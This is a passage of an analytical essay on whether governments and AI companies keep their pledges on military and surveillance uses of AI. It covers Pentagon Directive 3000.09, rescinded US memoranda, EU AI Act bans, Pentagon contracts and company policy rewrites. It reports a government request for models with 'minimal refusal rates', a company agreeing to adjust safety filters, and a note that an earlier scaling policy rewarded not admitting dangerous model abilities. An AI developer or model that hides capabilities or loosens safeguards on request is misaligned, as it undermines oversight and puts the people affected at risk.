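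A ruler can also protect one group of outsiders while robbing another. In 1283 Edward I of England complained that poor protection of property was keeping foreign merchants away and harming the whole kingdom. Seven years later he still wanted those merchants' trade, but he no longer needed loans from England's Jews. He expelled the Jews and took their houses and the debts owed to them.

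## What have governments promised about their own use of AI, and how easily can they take it back?

Governments have made many of their promises about AI in documents that a single official can replace. A government that can lawfully withdraw a promise can do that instead of breaking it, and so avoid most of the penalty. In the rule given earlier for when a government keeps its promise, an open withdrawal makes detection certain (p = 1), but no court can impose a penalty (qS = 0). With the other numbers from the earlier example, the government gains 10 by withdrawing and loses only 4 in future cooperation.

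### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration rewrote it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the policy allows weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves if they pass a review, contrary to some news reports that it bans them. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which means that people have to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not that they control it or approve each attack.

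The Pentagon has described the directive more reassuringly, saying in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually describes weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous. But the directive also covers weapons that select targets themselves, and it does not promise to keep a human in the loop.

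Most of the 2023 version's requirements are procedural. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before troops receive it. Testers must try it against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Developers must test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need".

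The Pentagon can also rewrite these requirements without anyone's consent. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 version had replaced "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will". An official told campaigners that the department was only following its style guide. That may well be true, and the change may have had no practical effect, but campaigners could only ask about it.

The June 2026 memorandum told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. There is a good case for regular revision. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should now cover the whole chain of software that leads to an attack, much of which a rule written for drones and missiles may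 miss. But Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to change slowly because a rule that is easy to revise binds nobody, and a yearly review gives the government a regular chance to weaken the directive.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) asked, for example, how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He also doubted that 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. He asked for answers within two weeks, but a single senator cannot compel a reply.

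Outsiders have little chance of discovering a breach. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, DefenseScoop reported. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit what a review revealed about a weapon's limits, but it also means that outsiders could not tell a missing review from a confidential one.

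### The list that Trump cancelled in one line

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. A framework published with it barred the military and the intelligence agencies from, among other things, using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They also had to keep a person involved in the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the bans repeated existing law, such as the one on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, but the limits on biometric inference and immigration decisions went further.

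Trump's June memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes the list. He didn't need a vote, a public consultation or a finding that the limits had done harm. The White House text gives general reasons. It says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy", slowed AI adoption and left the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers. It also argues that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

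Trump's pledge against surveillance is much shorter than Biden's list. It rules out surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", so it adds little to existing limits, and it permits more surveillance whenever Congress loosens the law or an official grants a new authorisation. Trump ordered more detailed rules for national security systems, also due within 90 days. Those rules could restore some of what he cancelled, since he asked for them to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. He also ordered a classified annex, and the public cannot rely on any limits in it because it isn't allowed to read them.

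A new president sometimes keeps the old promises. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's rules for civilian agencies with a memorandum, M-25-21. It kept many of the same protections for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements but must tell the budget office.

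A 2020 law requires the budget office to issue guidance on AI but lets the office decide most of the content. Another law requires most civilian agencies to publish yearly lists of the AI systems they use. Journalists and campaigners can therefore learn far more about AI in a benefits office than in an intelligence agency, whose use of AI in national security systems is exempt from the budget office's memo M-25-21.

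### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does. Under the defence act for 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 also requires notice of any waiver. These laws make it more likely that someone outside the Pentagon will detect a breach, but the secretary can still change the directive or skip a review as long as the Pentagon tells Congress.

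Congress, like the English Parliament after 1688, decides on military spending year by year, so it could use the information to refuse money for a weapon whose makers had skipped the review. But a majority from the president's own party may not want to, and cutting off money for a weapon during a war is as clumsy a penalty as cutting off money for a king's army.

The defence act for 2025 also declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attaches no penalty. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft act for 2027 would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand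 would prohibit that use.

The same draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and stop it. Most of this came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those other Democratic senators proposed.

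The House left more to the Pentagon. Its armed services committee told the department to write its own revision of the directive, taking many of the same issues into account. This version is broader in one respect, because the directive would have to cover the use of AI to plan missions. An analyst at the Hudson Institute called that a "big change" in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The full House passed its bill in July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's draft.

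Congress has come closer to acting on surveillance than it did with the defence bills. In April 2024 the House voted to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, but the Senate never voted on the bill. AI makes bought data more useful to an agency because a model can combine location records, purchases and social media posts that would have taken analysts months to connect.

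The Pentagon can start setting up a new command for drones and robots under powers it already has, but a limit that binds the defense secretary has to wait for a vote in Congress. Hegseth announced the command in September 2026, and creating it requires legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo of 30 November set out a timetable for getting it running by October 2027. If Congress does not legislate, the memo says, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Proceeding this way may be entirely lawful.

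### Declarations between states

In November 2023 the US State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It calls for legal reviews of new weapons, training for the people who use them and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration is not legally binding, and a government can abandon it without giving notice. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a new declaration, but the United States and China did not.

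Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and neither country is likely to let the other examine its launch systems. The statement may still be more believable than the wider declaration because neither side gains much by breaking it. A leader who handed this decision to a machine would give up control over the most important choice in a war and increase the risk of an accidental war. The temptation to do so could grow if a country feared an attack too fast for its leaders to answer.

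Talks on autonomous weapons began at the United Nations in 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons, and became more formal in 2017. They work by consensus, so any participating country can block a result. As of March 2026, countries had still not agreed on a definition of the weapons. Around 30 countries want a ban, but the United States does not support one. Its officials argue that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and kill fewer civilians.

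Countries that accept the need for some human role also describe that role differently. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another. A government can therefore claim to keep its promise while using much the same weapon that another government calls unacceptable.

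### The EU's bans and Hungary's cameras

The European Union's AI Act is much harder to revoke. Only the European Commission can propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states must approve it. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several uses of AI outright, for governments as well as companies. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority.

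Even this law can be weakened. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems, which cover many uses of AI in policing and border control, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the bans. Opponents had time to object while the Parliament and member states considered it, but they had no such time when Trump cancelled Biden's list.

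The larger gap is the exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which covers private contractors as well as state agencies. The EU's Court of Justice has held in other cases that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security, so the exemption has some limit. But someone has to find out about the surveillance and bring a case before a judge can apply that limit.

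Hungary shows how much depends on a country's own courts. A minister there, rather than a judge, can authorise secret surveillance on national security grounds. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the law allowing this gave people too little protection against abuse, and nearly a decade later Hungary had not fixed it.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Government politicians had introduced the bill the day before. Police could previously use the technology only for more serious offences, and the new law extended it to all petty offences. People who attended a banned march could be fined up to 200,000 forints, or about €500. A month later, parliament amended the constitution so that children's right to protection and development would override nearly every other right,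 including the right to assemble. The amendment made it harder for marchers to win in a Hungarian court.

Hungarian civil rights groups argued that the cameras broke the AI Act's ban. That depended partly on what counts as "live", because police could send pictures to a state institute, which would compare them with a database after a delay. The Act treats a short delay as live so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't specify how long a delay has to be before it no longer counts as live. The Hungarian government also chooses the national authority that enforces the Act, and each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies. The Commission can take a country to the EU court, but a ruling usually comes long after the march.

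Well over 100,000 people joined the Budapest march on 28 June 2025 despite the ban, and police announced in July that they would not pursue those who had attended. Weingast's model of citizens resisting together explains this better than the AI Act does. Each marcher ran a smaller risk because so many others went, and fining them all would have badly hurt the government politically. A few dozen protesters in a small town would not have had the same protection.

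Facial recognition has also spread where courts are strong, so weak courts cannot be the only cause. British police have greatly expanded their use of it. But in 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force stopped using it and, to comply with the ruling, wrote new rules limiting that freedom before it started again.

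The table applies the four questions from the first section to the main pledges, starting with those that are easiest to revoke.

| Pledge | Who can revoke it? | Who can see a breach? | Who can punish one? | Is the punisher independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Either leader | Almost nobody | The other country | Yes |
| Declaration on military AI | Any signatory, for itself | Mostly the signatory | Other states, by criticism | Yes |
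| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | The president | The agencies | The president and agency heads | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary | The Pentagon, and Congress through reports | Pentagon leaders, or Congress by refusing money | Only Congress |
| Rules for civilian agencies | The budget office | The public, in part | The budget office and agency heads | No |
| US reporting laws | Congress, usually with the president | The defence committees | Congress | Yes |
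| EU bans | The Commission, Parliament and member states together | Regulators and people affected | Regulators and courts | Varies by country |

The pledges that are hardest to revoke mostly leave out the uses that governments value most. The EU exempted national security, and Congress asked for reports on autonomous weapons but did not forbid any. We would expect this if governments accept binding limits mainly where they have little to gain by crossing them. The EU's example is therefore less encouraging for people worried about military AI or secret surveillance than its formal strength suggests.

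### How a voluntary system became compulsory

A few days before the June memorandum, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. In it, he asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, dates the order to 2 June and notes that it explicitly created no licensing requirement. Just Security said that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt.

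On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

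Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured OpenAI to do this, and that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried officials, and the government does not seem to have needed a formal order this time.

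The government's reason was security. The June order responded to fears that AI could automate cyberattacks and hit thousands of systems at once, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of Fable to such fears. If officials believed the model was dangerous, waiting for a voluntary process would have been hard to defend. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

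Critics suspected that the real motive was retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously frightened and saw the withdrawal as another attempt to hurt Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against this explanation, since OpenAI had no such dispute. But retaliation is still possible, because Anthropic had to pull models that people were already using, while OpenAI got a restricted launch.

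The government's motive affects which companies should worry. If it acted out of fear, any developer with a powerful enough model could be next. If it acted out of anger, a company might stay safe by remaining on good terms with the White House. Either way, the disclaimer protected no one. It said only that the order created no licensing requirement and made no promise about other powers the government already had, so officials didn't have to revoke it.

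Just Security's prediction about the courts was reasonable but did not help Anthropic. The government relied on an existing law, the 2018 export control statute, instead of inventing a permit scheme. That statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company may still be able to bring a constitutional claim. The withdrawal also lasted only 19 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly.

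The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats rival companies alike, and a company that suspects unfair treatment has no published standard to show a judge.

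## What have AI companies promised to refuse, and have they kept to it?

AI companies, like governments, usually rewrite an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each rewritten a prominent pledge since the start of 2024.

| Company and date | Old pledge | New version | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No use for "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No use to "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" | A clearer policy, with room for some national security work |
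| Google, 4 February 2025 | No weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Work should respect international law and human rights, and its benefits should "substantially outweigh" its risks | AI is now a general-purpose technology, and democracies should lead in it |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | No training or release of models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Existing safeguards stay, but many stronger ones become recommendations for the whole industry | Competitors have not made similar commitments, and tests of dangerous abilities are inconclusive |

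OpenAI dropped its ban on military use without announcing it, as one of many edits to its usage policy. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made the deletion widely known. A spokesperson said the new policy was easier to understand, and also that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second explanation is more convincing, because the old ban was already clear. The ban may never have offered much protection, though, since OpenAI would not say in 2023 whether it would enforce it.

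Google had made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help find targets, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published its principles. When Google rewrote them, its *Responsible AI* discussed global competition and supporting national security but did not mention the ban on weapons. Those are reasons to work with the armed forces, which the old principles already allowed, but they don't explain why Google needed to drop its promise not to build weapons.

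Anthropic's pledge covered what it would build, not what customers could do. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, a model that reached certain dangerous abilities would need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would pause development if it could not provide them. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached these abilities. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also said that some later safeguards might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*.

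The old pledge was always weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to keep a promise nobody will honour. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

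This defence is fair to Anthropic, but it does not make the company's other pledges easier to believe. Many people had taken the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. It then withdrew the commitment when keeping it threatened to become expensive, which is when commitments are supposed to hold. By 8 July the company had moved to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

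Yet in the same week as the February rewrite, Anthropic was refusing to remove its limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. So giving up one promise is poor evidence that a company will give up the rest. The pause would have let rivals overtake Anthropic in developing AI, whereas the limits on military use put only part of its business at risk, at least until the government threatened to punish it.

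### Who has accepted "any lawful use"?

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of records from these deals. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

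Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use AI companies' models on its classified networks under an *"any lawful use" term*, a contract clause that lets a government use a model for whatever the law allows. xAI agreed in the last week of February, and OpenAI signed on 27 February. Google followed in late April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. On 1 May the Pentagon, which the administration calls the War Department, published *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which listed eight companies that had agreed to "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was the only one of the four original contractors missing from the list.

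Signing a Pentagon contract did not necessarily break a pledge. Some of these companies had never promised to refuse military uses, and OpenAI says its contract protects its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google's contract says its AI "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

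Outsiders cannot compare the eight contracts because the Pentagon has not published them. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for the full text in July. She also asked whether he had offered any of the eight companies terms he had refused Anthropic, and why he had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

Even a lawsuit may not settle what a company agreed to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released under freedom of information law, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final text. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson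 also said that no active contract with OpenAI includes the phrase, so OpenAI's account may well be true. But neither side gave The Intercept the final contract, and the Pentagon blacked out the matching passage in a later version.

Companies still refuse some military work. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Refusing to build a particular weapon is easier than controlling a general-purpose model the customer already has, because Google could stop work on the drones without finding out what anyone was doing on a classified network.

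### What do compliance scores measure?

The most systematic check on company promises covers a different set of pledges, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

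The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing their model weights against theft. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which must be a mistake. If eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, the average can't exceed 20.8%.)

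Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. A company might protect its weights well but say nothing about how, because that could help a thief. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that make neither passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any real step towards a vague goal. Meta got its point on protecting children by working with child safety organisations, even though its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect.

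The study's larger limitation is that it scores what companies disclose, not whether they refuse a customer under pressure. None of the eight commitments required companies to turn away a government, so a company could meet all 30 indicators and accept every contract the Pentagon offered. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use during the period the study covers and still got the highest score.

### When Microsoft cut off a military customer

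Microsoft enforced a usage limit against a foreign military in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited such mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired a law firm to investigate.

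On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The investigators had relied on Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records, which showed, for example, how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. They had not looked at the recordings, because Microsoft also promises not to read its customers' data. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

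Microsoft's promise of privacy had therefore made its promise about surveillance harder to enforce. The same law firm had already done one review and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza, according to the digital rights group EFF. Whether the military was storing intercepted calls was a separate question, but the earlier review shows how much an investigation depends on knowing what to look for. Microsoft staff had also protested against the company's Israeli contracts, and a dozen were fired or arrested, The New Arab reported.

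The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, before the review ended, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. There were up to 8,000 terabytes of data, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but probably did little to stop it.

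Microsoft also had much less to lose by refusing Israel than it would have had by refusing the US government. Israel is a small part of its market and cannot keep it out of American defence work. Microsoft also continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. Smith said the company had applied its rule against mass surveillance "in every country around the world". Nobody outside can tell whether the rule applies to Microsoft's May 2026 contract with the Pentagon, because the company has not published it. Journalists would also find it much harder to discover a breach on a classified network.

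### What legally binds a company?

Anthropic has an unusual corporate structure meant to protect its mission from investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares, elects a majority of the board. According to Fortune's account of the October 2026 share filing, one special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven founders hold that share through a separate company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

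Outside shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to drop its limits to win a military contract. That removes a source of pressure, since some of its investors were unhappy with how its chief executive had handled the Pentagon. But the structure protects the founders' freedom to choose, which includes dropping the limits themselves. The trust already existed when Anthropic gave up its pause commitment. The trust's powers have no end date, but the company's rules allow them to be amended.

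Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do this. In Schelling's terms, the company has given the power to sue to these shareholders but not to the civilians its pledge on autonomous weapons is meant to protect.

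Consumer protection law reaches further because it prohibits companies from deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often used it against companies that broke their privacy policies, and in 2024 it warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms. If a company told customers that it refused surveillance work while secretly doing it, the FTC or a state attorney general might have a case. They would have to show that the false claim mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about customers' own data than for one about the use of AI in foreign wars. A company that openly drops a pledge before signing a conflicting contract probably hasn't deceived anyone.

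The FTC is also unlikely to enforce a company's promise to refuse the US government. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the remaining members would have to accuse a company of giving the administration what it wanted. State attorneys general are more independent, but they would struggle to get evidence about classified work.

Three states now regulate the largest AI developers directly.

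| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws cover catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and do not tell companies which customers to refuse. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise in that document has legal force until the company changes it, which it can do if it publishes the new version and its reasons. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company that let the Pentagon use its model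 for lawful surveillance would therefore not break its duties under the framework.

Even safety promises can fall outside these laws. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than Anthropic took in every half hour in early 2026.

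### Did staff and customers punish OpenAI?

The law does little to hold a company to its usage policy, so much depends on whether breaking a pledge drives away staff and customers. OpenAI discovered in early March 2026 that they could leave quickly. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. But a day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contacted the department about a deal for OpenAI. The two sides had an outline within 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

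Employees publicly criticised the deal, and at least one senior staff member resigned. Enough ChatGPT users switched to Claude to make it the top app in Apple's App Store. PauseAI, which campaigns against the development of more powerful AI, reported over 2.5 million signatures on a petition to boycott ChatGPT. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the switching is better evidence that people cared.

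Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and got the Pentagon to add a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. He also said Anthropic should be offered the same terms and should not be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI kept the contract, though the protests had improved its wording.

Google faced much less trouble when it signed two months later. More than 560 employees had published a letter opposing the deal, and by early May it had about a thousand signatures. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google could not veto uses and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request. Google told staff it was proud to work with the military. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the contract because the company had never clearly told them.

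In 2018 a staff revolt was enough to make Google give up Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven said staff now have less influence because technology companies have cut jobs, some managers hope AI will replace engineers, and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists employees once used to organise. By 2026 Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing might provoke the government.

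The first well-known company to give way therefore seems to suffer more damage to its reputation than those that follow. Customers who leave OpenAI over a military contract can go to Anthropic, but they have few alternatives once nearly every large supplier has signed one. xAI signed before OpenAI without a comparable backlash, presumably because fewer of its customers and staff had chosen it for its restraint. A government looking for a supplier can start with the company whose reputation would suffer least.

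### Could the companies refuse together?

In February, while Anthropic was still negotiating, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged Anthropic's competitors to reject the Pentagon's demand together. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, so if they had all refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept limits or settle for weaker AI. But xAI signed the same week, and the others had a strong incentive to follow.

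Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose four companies can supply the military, which will spend 12 in total. If all four insist on limits, the military accepts them and each company earns 3. If any company agrees to unlimited use, those that agree share the 12, but each loses 4 because staff and customers leave. Each company that refuses loses 2 through retaliation. The table shows what one company gains or loses from each choice.

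| What the other three do | It refuses | It agrees |
|---|---|---|
| All refuse | 3 | 8 |
| One agrees | −2 | 2 |
| Two agree | −2 | 0 |
| All agree | −2 | −1 |

Agreeing is always better for the individual company, yet if all four agree, each ends up with −1 instead of 3. Retaliation matters most in the last row. Without it, a company whose three rivals had agreed would lose nothing by refusing, so it would refuse. With retaliation, it would refuse only if breaking its pledge would lose it more than 5 in staff and customers. This may have been true of Anthropic, since its limits were part of what attracted its staff and customers.

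The German merchants in Bruges solved a similar problem by punishing towns that broke a boycott. If American AI companies tried this, they would risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients at public expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though the customer was a government and many people thought the lawyers deserved more.

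AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would be asking for limits on use, not more money. The Court has protected boycotts with political aims, notably one by Black residents of Mississippi against white merchants in the 1960s. But those residents were customers seeking equal rights, not competitors in the market they were boycotting. Good intentions may not help either, since in 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A court might judge a joint refusal over autonomous weapons more leniently than an agreement on prices, but a company could not count on that when deciding whether to join.

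An agreement meant to protect companies from retaliation could also give the government a lawful way to punish them. The Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, answers to the same president as the Pentagon, and the federal government can sue for triple damages when an illegal agreement harms it as a buyer.

The law allows each company to refuse on its own, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. A company can also announce that it will match a stricter rival, as Anthropic now does for some safety measures when the cost is similar. Neither approach lets companies punish one that stops refusing. However, they can lawfully lobby Congress together for a ban on the uses they would each like to refuse. Such a ban would apply to xAI as well as Anthropic, so no company would lose business to a rival by obeying it.

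## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic was alone in refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the government punished it the next day. The company sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions from much the same facts. The lawsuits also revealed the government's emails and internal memos, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described at length in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

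### The negotiation

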